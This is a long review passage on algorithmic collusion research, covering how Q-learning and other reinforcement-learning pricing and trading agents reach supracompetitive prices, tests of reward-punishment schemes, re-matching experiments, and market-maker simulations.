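Den Boer and colleagues object that most of these results are averages over many sessions. An average can show a drop and recovery even if many pairs did something else. They would prefer a formal definition of a reward-punishment scheme and a count of the pairs that meet it. They also recommend testing permanent price increases and decreases.

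They then show that a pair can have exactly the right price pattern without being in equilibrium. Their example uses the two-price game, where C is the high price of 1.925 and D is the low price of 1.473. Four letters describe a firm's rule, giving in order its price after a period in which both firms charged C, only the rival charged D, only the firm itself charged D, and both charged D.

Firm 1 uses the rule CCDC, so it charges the low price only if it alone did so in the previous period. Firm 2 uses CDCC, so it charges the low price only if firm 1 alone did so. Both firms start at the high price, and the researcher forces firm 1 to cut its price in period 1:

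| Period | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.3375 | Both follow their rules |
| 1 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.3679 | Firm 1 has to cut its price |
| 2 | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.2229 | Only firm 1 charged the low price in period 1 |
| 3 | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.3375 | Both charged the low price in period 2 |

Firm 1's gain and loss are the same as under win-stay-lose-shift, so the price cut is unprofitable once δ exceeds about 0.27. The rival cut its price in response, prices recovered, and the firm that undercut lost money, as in the simulations.

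But firm 2 isn't playing a best response. If firm 2 alone charges the low price, firm 1 charges the high price again in the next period. Firm 2 could therefore undercut forever and earn 0.3679 per period instead of 0.3375.

The example shows that the price pattern doesn't prove that a pair is in equilibrium. However, this pair passes the test only when firm 1 is forced to cut its price. If the researcher forces firm 2 to cut instead, firm 1 doesn't respond and the cut is profitable. Calvano and colleagues' two programs start out identical, so each should be equally likely to have this weakness. If most of their pairs had been like this one, about half of the forced cuts would have been profitable. Fewer than 5 percent were, so pairs with this weakness must have been rare. A test based on single price cuts could still miss pairs that are vulnerable to a longer series of price changes.

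### Price rises that start price wars

In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that price rises also lead to aggressive price wars. This is strange behaviour for a firm trying to protect a high price. When both firms charge 1.78, each earns about 0.32 per period. If one raises its price to 1.93, the other can earn about 0.40 by keeping its own price at 1.78.

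Epivent and Lambin also found that programs can settle on outcomes worse than Nash and punish departures from them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe one such case, in which the range of prices programs can choose from extends further below the Nash price. The programs punish a rival for raising its price towards the Nash price, which keeps profits low.

Epivent and Lambin acknowledge that neither result rules out an equilibrium. Win-stay-lose-shift, which can be a collusive equilibrium, also responds to a price rise with low prices. In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues point out that grim trigger punishes price rises too, and they still consider the collusion genuine. But they find it "puzzling" that programs would learn this by trial and error.

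### Testing each pair separately

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether individual pairs had learned to deter price cuts. They trained 1,024 pairs in the baseline market for two million periods each, then froze their policies by switching off learning and exploration. The average collusion index (CI) was 0.67.

They first repeated the original test. After a forced cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and both prices returned to their earlier level or cycle in 1,006. This largely answers den Boer and colleagues' concern about averages, because nearly every pair shows the pattern. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. On average over all pairs, it raised the forced agent's profit by 0.035 at first and lowered its later discounted profit by 0.208. In the other 78 pairs, the rival responded too mildly to cancel the initial gain.

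Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival's price dropped in 960 pairs, from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51, and then recovered. This confirms Epivent and Lambin's finding.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each of the 2,048 agents with a scripted rival that played grim trigger. Both sides started at a high price, but 1,577 agents (77 percent) undercut the rival within four periods. The rival then charged the Nash price for the rest of the test, and high prices never returned. They conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. Across nine scripted rivals, including some that never punished, the average CI was only 0.155. Coordination also largely broke down when agents from different training runs played each other.

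Two features of the grim-trigger test weaken its evidence against the punishment explanation. The agents' policies were frozen, so they could not learn how the new rival would react. An agent that had settled at a different price with its training partner also began the test in an unfamiliar state, so its low price could have been part of its usual path back to the price it had learned. The test does show that the agents' restraint towards their partners does not come from a general ability to recognise and avoid punishment.

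Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared each agent's reaction to its rival's last price with the reaction that would earn the most in a single period. The correlation averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. This low average isn't strong evidence against punishment, because a firm using grim trigger wouldn't match the one-period best response either.

The agents could have stored a clear punishment rule in their tables. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand, using the same 225 states and 15 prices. Under one rule, the firm charges the Nash price as long as its rival undercuts, and then forgives, while under the other it never forgives. Both rules worked as intended against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods.

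### Why prices return

Two frozen policies with a one-period memory always respond to the same pair of prices in the same way, so each of the 225 possible states leads to exactly one next state. Because the number of states is finite, prices must eventually settle at one constant pair or in a repeating cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this constant pair or cycle an attractor.

They traced the path from every state for every pair of agents. In 914 pairs, or 89 percent, all 225 states led to the same attractor, so these pairs always return to their long-run prices, whatever a researcher forces either agent to charge.

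For comparison, they repeated the impulse-response test on 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random numbers:

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attractors per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Tests in which prices returned to their earlier level or cycle | 99.2 percent | 70.4 percent |
| Average number of periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns that ended at a CI above 0.3 | 94.2 percent | 68.2 percent |

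Prices recovered in 70 percent of tests with the random tables, which had not learned anything, so a recovery is weak evidence of punishment. Training made the recovery faster and more reliable, and the pairs more often returned to high prices.

Calvano and colleagues had already seen the same structure in 2020. In 92 percent of their sessions, the pair reached its long-run prices from every state. In one session they examined closely, the return took six periods on average and never more than 18. Prices first moved down towards the competitive level and then climbed, even if both firms had departed from their usual prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish departures and then restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the pair returns because its policies lead to no other long-run prices.

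A single attractor fits both explanations. In the two-price game, a pair using win-stay-lose-shift returns to the high price from all four states, yet its rules deter undercutting. To tell whether the threat of punishment sustains high prices, researchers need to know whether a firm could earn more by departing from those prices.

### The most profitable deviation

In the impulse-response test, the forced agent undercuts once and then returns to its old rule. A firm seeking extra profit could instead plan several prices ahead, taking the rival's reactions into account. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used dynamic programming to calculate the best such plan against each agent's frozen partner. This method finds the best price in each state by counting both the immediate profit and the value of the next state.

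The best plan raised discounted profit by an average of 17.5 percent, with a median gain of 16.2 percent and a maximum of 93.7 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

One quick undercut before a price war could not produce the average gain. For a firm in a pair that charges 1.78, a gain of 17.5 percent means earning about 0.38 per period. Even if the firm always undercuts by the most profitable amount, it can earn that much only if its rival charges about 1.84 or more on average. The firm would have to choose prices that lead the rival's learned rule to keep the rival's price high.

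The agents don't find such plans because, once their rivals stop pricing mostly at random, the pair stays close to its usual prices and rarely reaches the states a profitable plan would pass through. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest the result is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent's expectations are correct for the prices the pair charges but untested for other prices. The coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza described may produce such outcomes, since it also leaves agents with mistaken estimates of what other prices would earn.

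Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the rival's reaction deters a single price cut. They call the deterrence incomplete because it doesn't extend to the most profitable plan for deviating. In their view, high prices last because neither agent tries the profitable deviations.

If so, a firm with better software could profit by departing from the high price, and Calvano and colleagues' reason for expecting genuine collusion to last would no longer apply. But 17.5 percent is an upper limit that a real firm would struggle to reach. The firm would need to know its rival's price in every state to calculate the best plan, and the rival would have to keep its policy frozen. A rival that was still learning could change its prices in response.

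### Small losses in 2020 and large gains in 2026

In the 2020 study, programs lost only 0.2 percent, on average, by not playing a best response, and both programs were playing one in about half of sessions. Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a very smart opponent would have little room to exploit the trained programs. A possible gain of 17.5 percent seems to contradict this.

Differences in training may explain some of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until they met the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent, still about 50 times the loss reported in 2020. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in all five pairs.

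Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two studies measured different things. They read the 2020 procedure as calculating what a program could gain by changing its price once and then returning to its learned rule. The 0.2 percent figure also covers only the states that a pair of programs visits. A profitable plan may begin with a price change that loses money by itself but leads to an unvisited state where the program can do better.

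Small improvements in those other states can add up to a large gain. Suppose that in every period of the plan, the firm's choice is worth 0.9 percent of its total discounted profit more than following its old rule from that point. With δ = 0.95, the total gain is

0.9 percent / (1 − 0.95) = 18 percent

The 2020 study reported an average loss of 1.8 percent across all states. If that figure measures the gain from changing one price, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe, it is consistent with a plan that gains 17.5 percent.

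The 2020 paper doesn't make clear whether they are right. Calvano and colleagues say they found the value of each price by solving a system of linear equations. This fits a calculation in which the program returns to its learned rule, because searching for the best complete plan would make the equations nonlinear. But Calvano and colleagues also say they compared the learned rules with best responses to the rival, and a best response would normally be chosen from plans of any length.

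If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, the sessions that Calvano and colleagues counted as equilibria passed a weaker test than equilibrium requires. The small losses would then add little to the finding that a one-period price cut is unprofitable. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are wrong, the two studies disagree about how often Q-learning reaches an equilibrium, and five pairs trained to the original stopping rule are too few to resolve the disagreement.

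The audit covers only tabular Q-learning, in one demand model and mainly with one list of 15 prices. Its argument about attractors also requires a finite number of states, so it does not directly apply to agents that choose from a continuous range of prices. Frick's agents choose from such a range, and even the weaker form of deterrence appeared in 36 percent of tests, much less often than in either Q-learning study.

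## What happens when the opponent changes

The simulated firms usually run the same algorithm with the same settings and start learning together, which real competitors are unlikely to do. Several researchers have changed the opponent to see how much collusion remains.

### A new partner with the same algorithm

Calvano and colleagues made the smallest change. They took programs that had finished learning in separate sessions, paired them with new partners and switched off exploration, but let them keep updating their tables. The average profit gain Δ fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. The spacing of the price list can account for 12 of those 20 points. At first the programs kept charging prices that had worked with their old partners. Then they adapted, and Δ rose quickly to somewhat below its original level. It recovered fully only when exploration was switched back on.

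The programs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that was still tens of thousands of periods. If prices changed once an hour, every 10,000 periods would take about 14 months, and the firms would be relearning with real customers during that time.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also switched learning off to test what agents retain from training. They used the baseline market with 20 prices and eight cost levels between 1 and 1.7, and raised product quality along with cost to keep the Nash and monopoly profits the same. With their training partners, the agents reached an average Δ between 70 and 87 percent, depending on cost. When the researchers paired agents with the same cost from different sessions, average profit fell to the Nash level and stayed there even when the new pairs ran until their prices settled.

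Eschenbaum and colleagues also matched agents with rivals whose costs differed from those of their training partners. Δ was 72 percent lower on average than in training. The drop was smaller when the costs were further apart, but this was because the lower-cost firm earned high profits, not because the firms coordinated better.

In the largest test of this kind, a 2026 audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made 2,000 random re-matchings among their 1,024 trained pairs. With learning off, the average collusion index (CI) fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a fall in the average price from about 1.78 to 1.53. Few pairs priced near that average. Prices were concentrated at the bottom of the list and in a broad band above it, and 7.4 percent of the re-matched pairs priced below the Nash level. The agents were therefore following rules learned with different partners, which did not fit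 together, rather than switching to competitive pricing.

### Why the rules do not fit

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown to overfitting, which happens when a program learns details of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. A pricing agent learns mostly from one partner's responses, so its pricing rule may work only with that partner.

In the two-price game, two rules that can each sustain the high price against a copy of themselves can fail to sustain it against each other. Suppose one firm has learned win-stay-lose-shift, which sets the high price only if the two firms' prices matched last period. The other has learned a one-period version of grim trigger, which sets the high price only if both firms charged it last period. If both firms start at the low price, the first firm then charges the high price while the second stays low. Because their prices now differ,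 both firms charge the low price next, and the sequence repeats. The win-stay-lose-shift firm earns 0.170 per period on average, less than the 0.2229 it would earn if both firms always charged the Nash price. The grim-trigger firm earns 0.295.

These two firms would keep charging the high price if they started there. The same is true of some re-matched agents in the 15-price game. If two agents each settled at a constant 1.78 with partners who also charged 1.78, both have learned to charge 1.78 after seeing that pair of prices, so they will hold that price together if they start there. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched agents from pairs that had settled at the same price and found an average CI of only 0.138, but they averaged over all 225 possible starting states, only one of which is the shared price. Their result shows that re-matched agents rarely reach a high price, but not whether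 they could hold one they already shared.

Agents that fail to collude with a new opponent may still have been colluding with their original one. Repeated games have many equilibria, and a strategy from one need not work with a strategy from another. But the re-matching results do rule out that the agents learned a general ability to collude. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the collusion "a convention a pair keeps". Their tests against scripted rivals support this description, since the agents' average CI was only 0.22 even against a rival that always charged the monopoly price.

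### Agents that see only their own price

If agents overfit because they can react to too many details, giving them less information might help. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore trained agents that saw only their own previous price. With 20 prices, this reduces the number of states from 400 to 20. Profits were high only in some markets, mainly those with higher costs, but where profits were high, they barely changed when the agents met new partners.

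Eschenbaum and colleagues' label for this, robust collusion, is questionable. Once such an agent's policy is frozen, its prices depend only on its own starting price and not on anything its rival does, which is why a new partner makes no difference. A rival could therefore undercut the agent forever without provoking a response, so the threat of punishment cannot be keeping the prices high. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the agents continue learning with their new partners, profits fell, which suggests that the high prices depended partly on the agents not learning any further.

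Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried the same restriction in the baseline market, where the unit cost is 1. Q-learning agents ended close to the Nash price when they saw only their own last one or two prices, and charged more when they saw their last three. This is consistent with the earlier study, where low-cost markets did not produce high profits.

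### Replacing one of the Q-learners

Den Boer and colleagues asked what a firm would gain by using a different algorithm from its rival. They chose Exp3, a standard method for bandit problems. Exp3 keeps a running score for each of its own prices and draws the next price at random, with higher-scoring prices much more likely. It does not react to the rival's last price.

The scoring corrects for how rarely the program tries a price. Suppose profits are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the program has a 10 percent chance of choosing a price that earns 0.3. When the program charges that price, the price receives 1 − (1 − 0.3)/0.1, or −6 points. In every other period it receives 1 point. The average is 0.1 · (−6) + 0.9 · 1 = 0.3, the price's actual profit. Den Boer and colleagues discounted later points and proved a limit on how much worse Exp3 can do than the best single price, whatever the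 rival does.

They then ran both algorithms in the 15-price market and measured each firm's total discounted profit from the first period onwards. The scores use the same scale as Δ:

| δ | Periods counted | Two Q-learners | Exp3 against Q-learning | Q-learning against Exp3 | Two Exp3 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 165 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 842 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
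| 0.999 | 8,449 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 0.9999 | 84,516 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

At δ = 0.95, the choice between Q-learning and Exp3 hardly matters, because 165 periods are too few for either program to learn much. Den Boer and colleagues consider δ = 0.9999 reasonable for a firm that changes prices daily and faces an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent. At that value, the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm does better with Exp3 whether its rival uses Q-learning (0.62 versus 0.49) or Exp3 (0.37 versus 0.26), but both firms earn less if they both choose Exp3 than if they both choose Q-learning.

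But we can learn little about collusion from these scores. Random pricing alone scores 0.50 on this list, and with β at 4 × 10⁻⁶ and later periods discounted at δ = 0.9999, about 96 percent of a Q-learner's choices are random. A firm that always charged 1.58 against a completely random rival would score about 0.79, so Exp3's advantage comes mainly from learning to exploit random pricing. When den Boer and colleagues used a list centred on the Nash price, Q-learning still lost to Exp3, but profits were well below the Nash level.

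The comparison is therefore good evidence that a firm should not put an untrained Q-learner into a live market, but it does not test a pair that has already learned to charge high prices. For that case, den Boer and colleagues suggest a program that exploits a rival using win-stay-lose-shift. The program would switch between following that rule and charging only the low price, following the rule just often enough to keep the rival using it.

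### A newcomer against a trained program

Deng and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners for a million periods, then froze one agent and replaced its partner with a new program that started with no knowledge of the market. The new program used either a deep Q-network or proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and had 100,000 periods to learn.

The frozen Q-learner kept its price at about 1.8 against the deep Q-network and 1.75 against PPO, while both opponents settled at around 1.6. At prices of 1.6 and 1.8, the firm with the lower price earns about 0.363 per period, more than the 0.3375 each firm would earn if both charged the monopoly price. The other firm earns about 0.218, slightly less than the Nash profit. This matches the reported results, in which the opponents' Δ was mostly above 1 and the Q-learner's was around 0.

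This supports the audit's finding that a frozen policy allows a profitable deviation. These newcomers found one by trial and error, whereas the audit's calculation assumed full knowledge of the rival's rule. The rival did not punish sustained undercutting enough to make it unprofitable. As in the audit, though, the rival could not adapt.

Abada and colleagues report similar results from a market in which firms choose quantities. They compared Q-learning with Exp3, Reinforce and an actor-critic method. Reinforce adjusts the probability of each action directly according to its results, while the actor-critic method uses one neural network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. The actor-critic program consistently earned more than the Q-learner it played against, and the seemingly collusive outcomes disappeared when more sophisticated algorithms competed. Abada and colleagues suggest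 this may be because all three alternatives learn a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action.

More advanced algorithms don't always compete. In the baseline market, Deng and colleagues found a Δ of about 0.6 for two Q-learners, 0.1 for two deep Q-networks and close to 0 for two PPO programs. But Hettich's deep Q-networks reached 63 percent in runs of the same length, and Frick's PPO programs reached more than 80 percent. Deng and colleagues argue that deep Q-networks resist collusion because they learn from random samples of stored experience, which breaks the connection between one period and the next. But Hettich's programs learned from random samples too. Tuning is a likelier explanation, since Deng and colleagues used the same network design for both methods to make the comparison fair, whereas Hettich searched for settings that worked well.

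Deng and colleagues also paired a deep Q-network with a PPO program and concluded that diversity makes high prices less likely, but their evidence is weak. Both methods already priced close to the Nash level against copies of themselves, so mixing them may not explain a low price. In one version of the experiment, PPO stayed near the Nash price while the deep Q-network's price drifted up towards the monopoly level, so some customers were paying more. The researchers also trained the two programs in parallel markets and exchanged copies every 1,000 periods, rather than having them learn continuously in one shared market.

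### The same algorithm with different settings

Two firms that both use Q-learning could still set it up differently. Deng and colleagues gave two Q-learners unequal learning rates, ranging from 0.01 to 0.5. The faster learner usually charged less and earned more, and the gap was widest when the rates were furthest apart. So a firm that expected its rival to learn slowly would have a reason to choose a higher rate.

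In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) found that it is hard for every firm to earn a supracompetitive profit when agents have different settings. They point out that earlier robustness checks changed the settings for all agents at once. For example, Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed and showed that collusion does not require one particular value of either, but both firms always used the same combination.

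Unequal memory has a less consistent effect. Siegieda studied it in Klein's game, in which firms take turns and choose from seven prices. One firm always remembered its rival's last price. The other remembered the same, its own last price as well, or nothing at all. Each version had 1,000 runs:

| Final outcome | Equal memory | Rival remembers more | Rival remembers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 2/3 | 3.3 percent | 3.2 percent | 1.0 percent |
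| Both charge 1/2, the monopoly price | 25.2 percent | 51.2 percent | 8.4 percent |
| Both charge 1/3 | 42.0 percent | 40.6 percent | 16.4 percent |
| Both charge 1/6 | none | none | 74.2 percent |
| Price cycles | 29.5 percent | 5.0 percent | none |

When the rival had more memory, the share of runs that reached the monopoly price doubled, mostly because fewer runs produced price cycles. In the cycles that remained, the firm with more memory earned 0.132 per period and the other earned only 0.059. The average price barely changed, because the cycles had already averaged close to the monopoly price.

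Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion, and also writes that prices are higher with a memoryless rival than with equal memory. Prices do become more stable with a memoryless rival, but the reported outcomes imply that they are lower on average, at about 0.23 compared with 0.42 when memory is equal. Siegieda classifies the price of 1/6 as minimally supracompetitive because it earns each firm 0.069, slightly more than the 0.061 of the most competitive price cycle. But 1/6 is also a Nash price of the one-time game, because a firm that raises its price from there sells nothing and the only lower price on the list is zero. About three-quarters of the runs with a memoryless rival were therefore competitive in the usual sense.

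### Algorithms that keep prices high against different rivals

Bhole and Surana provide the main opposing evidence. In their simulations of seven algorithms, tacit collusion was robust to competing firms choosing different algorithms, which contradicts the idea that collusion requires identical programs.

The best performers retaliate and then forgive, which may explain the difference. This resembles tit-for-tat, a rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Such a rule works with many partners because its response to a price cut is simple and easy to recognise. A Q-learner's table, by contrast, contains 225 separate responses learned against one opponent. An algorithm that uses a clear rule like tit-for-tat in every market should cope much better with new opponents, but if its designers supplied the rule, the collusion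 is not spontaneous.

Grondin and colleagues reach a similar position with a different method. They gave an agent two objectives, so that it learned both to exploit regularities in its rivals' pricing and to model how those rivals behave. This produced much the same high prices as in earlier studies, and the results were more robust to differences between agents. They build on the idea of adversarial collusion, in which one firm works out how its rivals' programs respond and steers them towards prices that raise everyone's profits. The rivals have no reason to intervene, since they are earning more. The firms don't need an agreement, but one of them has to set out to influence the others, so at least one firm intends the collusion.

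### Would firms end up with matching algorithms?

If a better algorithm can exploit Q-learning, a firm choosing software independently has little reason to pick Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues give this as one reason not to treat the simulations as a warning about real markets, noting that Q-learning loses to "the first alternative pricing rule". They argue that anyone who claims an algorithm is collusive should show that it performs well against reasonable competitors, or explain why firms would use it anyway.

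One possible reason is that managers expect their rivals to respond to an upgrade, which would end both firms' high prices. Abada and colleagues find that seeming collusion is one possible equilibrium when managers choose algorithms, though not the only one. They suggest that choosing an overly simple algorithm could itself be a sign of tacit collusion. Managers would then be colluding through their choice of software, and a competition authority would need to examine both why the firms bought it and what it does.

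Firms could also have matching programs because they buy them from the same supplier. Deng and colleagues note that many sellers on Amazon and eBay use third-party pricing software, and that Expedia and Booking.com offer pricing tools to hotels. Eschenbaum and colleagues add that pricing specialists may know a good deal about their competitors' work, so an industry could converge on one way of designing pricing programs even without a common supplier.

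Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) report in *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* that apparent collusion can arise when a central distributor supplies firms with certain common machine-learning algorithms, even if the distributor has done nothing to favour high prices. They also find that the outcome depends heavily on the algorithm, and that under some conditions nobody can know in advance whether collusion will occur.

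For Q-learning, though, a shared supplier is not enough to produce coordination. The re-matched agents had identical algorithms and settings but still failed to coordinate. The supplier would have to sell competing firms two agents that had trained together, or let their programs learn against each other in the live market for a long time. Sharing an algorithm matters more when coordination does not depend on learned reactions to a particular partner. This is true of the UCB programs that Hansen, Misra and Pai studied, because identical programs with little noise in their profits try the same prices at the same time.

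Grondin and colleagues agree that a shared pre-trained algorithm, or an agreement on settings, could in theory restore the high prices that unequal settings undermine. They cite a brief in which the US Federal Trade Commission argues that competition law already prohibits both practices. These arrangements, which would most reliably produce matching Q-learners, also leave evidence of contact between competitors, either directly or through a common supplier.

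## Market-making and trading agents

A market maker, also called a dealer, quotes one price at which it will buy an asset and a higher one at which it will sell. If it does both, it earns the difference, called the spread. A shop can tell what it earned on each sale because it knows what its stock cost, but a dealer trades without knowing what the asset will turn out to be worth. Some customers know more than the dealer does and buy mainly when its price is too low, which economists call adverse selection.

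In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) simulate a simple market for an asset that pays either 0 or 4, with equal probability. A client values the asset at its payoff plus a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5, that reflects a personal need to trade. The client buys if the dealer's price is below this value. If the dealer sells at 2, the asset's average payoff, clients buy 66 percent of the time when the asset is worth 4, but only 34 percent of the time when it is worth 0. The dealer loses money because the assets it sells are worth 2.62 on average.

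The dealer breaks even at a price of 2.68. In the standard theory, by Glosten and Milgrom, competition between just two dealers lowers the price to this level. Dealers therefore earn no profit at the competitive benchmark, whereas firms in the pricing game earn a profit even at the Nash price.

### Market makers that stop undercutting

Colliard and colleagues gave each of two dealers a Q-learning program that chose from 139 prices between 1.1 and 14.9. The highest Nash price of these is 2.8. The programs had no memory of past prices and received only their own profit as feedback after each client. Each of the 1,000 simulations ran for a million clients, and through random exploration alone a program would have tried each price about 90 times.

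Both dealers ended at the same price in every simulation, and that price was always above the competitive level. It averaged 4.97, with a standard deviation of 0.73. The monopoly price is about 6.55, so the average gives a collusion index (CI) of about 0.58. If both dealers charge 5, their profit gain Δ is about 0.86.

At a shared price of 5, each dealer earns 0.30 per client on average. Either could earn 0.59 by charging 4.9, because it would no longer have to split the sales. But the profit at 4.9 varies widely from one client to the next. About 70 percent of the time the client doesn't buy and the dealer earns nothing. It earns 0.9 if it sells an asset worth 4, and 4.9 if it sells one worth 0. The standard deviation of this profit is about 1.3, more than four times the average gain from undercutting, so a few unlucky attempts can make 4.9 look worse than 5.

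The gain from undercutting is larger when prices are high, so the programs learn to undercut early in training. As prices fall, the gain shrinks relative to the noise while the programs experiment less often. The average price stopped falling after roughly 20,000 clients.

Colliard and colleagues rule out tacit collusion as the cause of the high prices, because their programs have no memory and so cannot punish a rival. Their result supports the claim that prices end up high, but not the claim that agents learn a collusive strategy.

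If noise keeps prices high, noisier markets should have higher markups. Colliard and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first made clients' personal needs more varied. The programs' spread widened, although in theory the competitive spread narrows because a purchase then reveals less about the asset. They then removed adverse selection while keeping the probability of a sale at each price the same. The variance of a dealer's profit from charging 4.9 against a rival at 5 rose from 1.81 to 2.93, and dealers earned more per trade. The average gain from undercutting also rose, which should have made undercutting easier to learn, but the extra noise seems to have had a larger effect. If real dealers learn this way, their markups could be highest in risky assets with few informed traders.

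Noise makes learning harder for each dealer, and so does a rival that keeps changing its price. When Colliard and colleagues fixed one dealer's price at 5, the other dealer learned to undercut it, but its average price took about 46,000 clients to reach 4.9.

The trained dealers reacted to bad news much faster than to good news. When the gap between the asset's two possible payoffs widened from 4 to 7, adverse selection became more costly, and the average spread rose from about 3 to almost 4 within a few hundred clients. When the gap narrowed to 1, the spread did not change. Lower profits reduce a dealer's estimate of what its current price earns until another price has a higher estimate, whereas higher profits raise that estimate, so the dealer keeps its current price.

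### Inventory, tick size and other algorithms

Real dealers also buy, and may be left with assets that lose value before they can sell them. Han (2022), in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, included this inventory risk in a repeated game between independent Q-learning programs and found that adding dealers did not necessarily eliminate supracompetitive spreads. Colliard and colleagues increased the number of dealers to as many as ten and found that spreads narrowed gradually, although in theory two dealers are enough for full competition.

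Cont and Xiong's *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets* (2023) also includes inventory costs, but its dealers face no adverse selection. They learn with deep reinforcement learning, and their spreads ended strictly above the competitive equilibrium. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) describes this outcome as tacit collusion. That label calls for caution, because the dealers in Colliard and colleagues' study reached wide spreads with no means of punishing each other.

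*Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (Cartea, Chang and Penalva, 2022) examines the effect of the tick size, the smallest step between two allowed prices. Its market makers use a bandit algorithm with no memory of past prices, offer differentiated products and face no adverse selection. They earn more than they would under competition, and the outcome depends on the tick size. This paper and a second one by Cartea and co-authors also develop methods for determining which families of learning algorithms can settle away from the Nash equilibrium.

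Colliard and colleagues found that a smaller tick can hurt customers, although regulators usually expect it to help them by making undercutting cheaper. When the researchers reduced the tick from 1 to 0.1, the average spread widened, and it narrowed only slightly when they reduced the tick further. A smaller tick gives the programs more prices to learn about with the same number of experiments. When the researchers added enough exploration to keep the number of tries per price constant, a smaller tick did narrow the spread. The effect of the recent US tick reduction from one cent to half a cent could therefore depend on whether dealers adjust their software.

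### Traders with private information

Market makers set prices, while informed traders choose how much to buy or sell at the price their orders help to create. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, study programs that trade on private information. Their market extends a classic model by Kyle and has four kinds of participant:

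- Two informed traders know what the asset will be worth at the end of the period.
- Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news, buying when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and selling when it is above.
- A market maker sees the total of the informed and noise orders, but not who placed them, and sets the price to limit both its inventory and its pricing errors.

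Each period has a new asset, which expires at the end. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than its long-run average. In the baseline market, each unit ordered raises the price by about 0.002. At the Nash equilibrium each informed trader orders about 167 units, and under full collusion each orders 125. Their average profits are then:

| | Rival orders 125 | Rival orders 167 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader orders 125 | 62.5 | 52.1 |
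| Trader orders 167 | 69.4 | 55.6 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Collusion here means trading too cautiously, much like the firms that restrict output in quantity competition.

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs that choose among 15 order sizes. Each program bases its choice on the current asset value and the previous period's price and asset value. The researchers set the discount factor δ to 0.95 and ran 1,000 sessions per experiment. A session ended only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods.

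The programs earned more than the Nash profit in many of these markets, for two reasons. The first resembles the price wars in Green and Porter's theory. A program cannot see its rival's order, but it can compare the last price with the last asset value. If both programs held back, the price will have moved only moderately towards the asset's value. A larger move suggests that someone ordered more, and the programs respond by trading aggressively.

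Dou and colleagues explain how this develops without anyone designing it. At first, the programs learn that large orders are profitable against a rival that trades at random. Once both trade aggressively, these orders earn less. Through occasional experiments, the programs then learn that small orders earn more after a moderate price move. When both place small orders, the price again moves moderately, so the pattern repeats. After strong price moves, they still find it best to trade aggressively, which works as a punishment.

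This route requires an informative price. In the example above, one trader's switch from 125 to 167 units raises the price by a further 0.08. If noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 0.1 units, the price is almost free of noise and the switch is easy to detect. If the standard deviation is 100 units, noise typically moves the price by 0.2 and hides the switch. Dou and colleagues prove that price-trigger collusion is impossible when noise is high or when there are too few information-insensitive investors. With too few of these investors, the market maker concentrates on inferring the asset's value from the orders. Informed traders must then trade cautiously even without colluding, to protect their information, so prices reveal too little for them to monitor each other.

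The second route, over-pruning, occurs in those noisier or less informative markets. When noise traders happen to buy alongside a program, they push up the price it pays, and it loses more on larger orders. The program then gives that order size a low estimate and rarely tries it again, so the mistake persists. After a lucky result, however, the program keeps choosing that order size until further results correct the estimate. Over time this asymmetry eliminates large orders. These persistent, untested mistakes also resemble the coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza found, but here market noise creates them.

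Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The two respond differently to changes in the market:

| Change | Price-trigger collusion | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| More informed traders | Weaker | Weaker |
| More noise trading | Weaker | Stronger |
| Higher δ | Stronger | Little effect |

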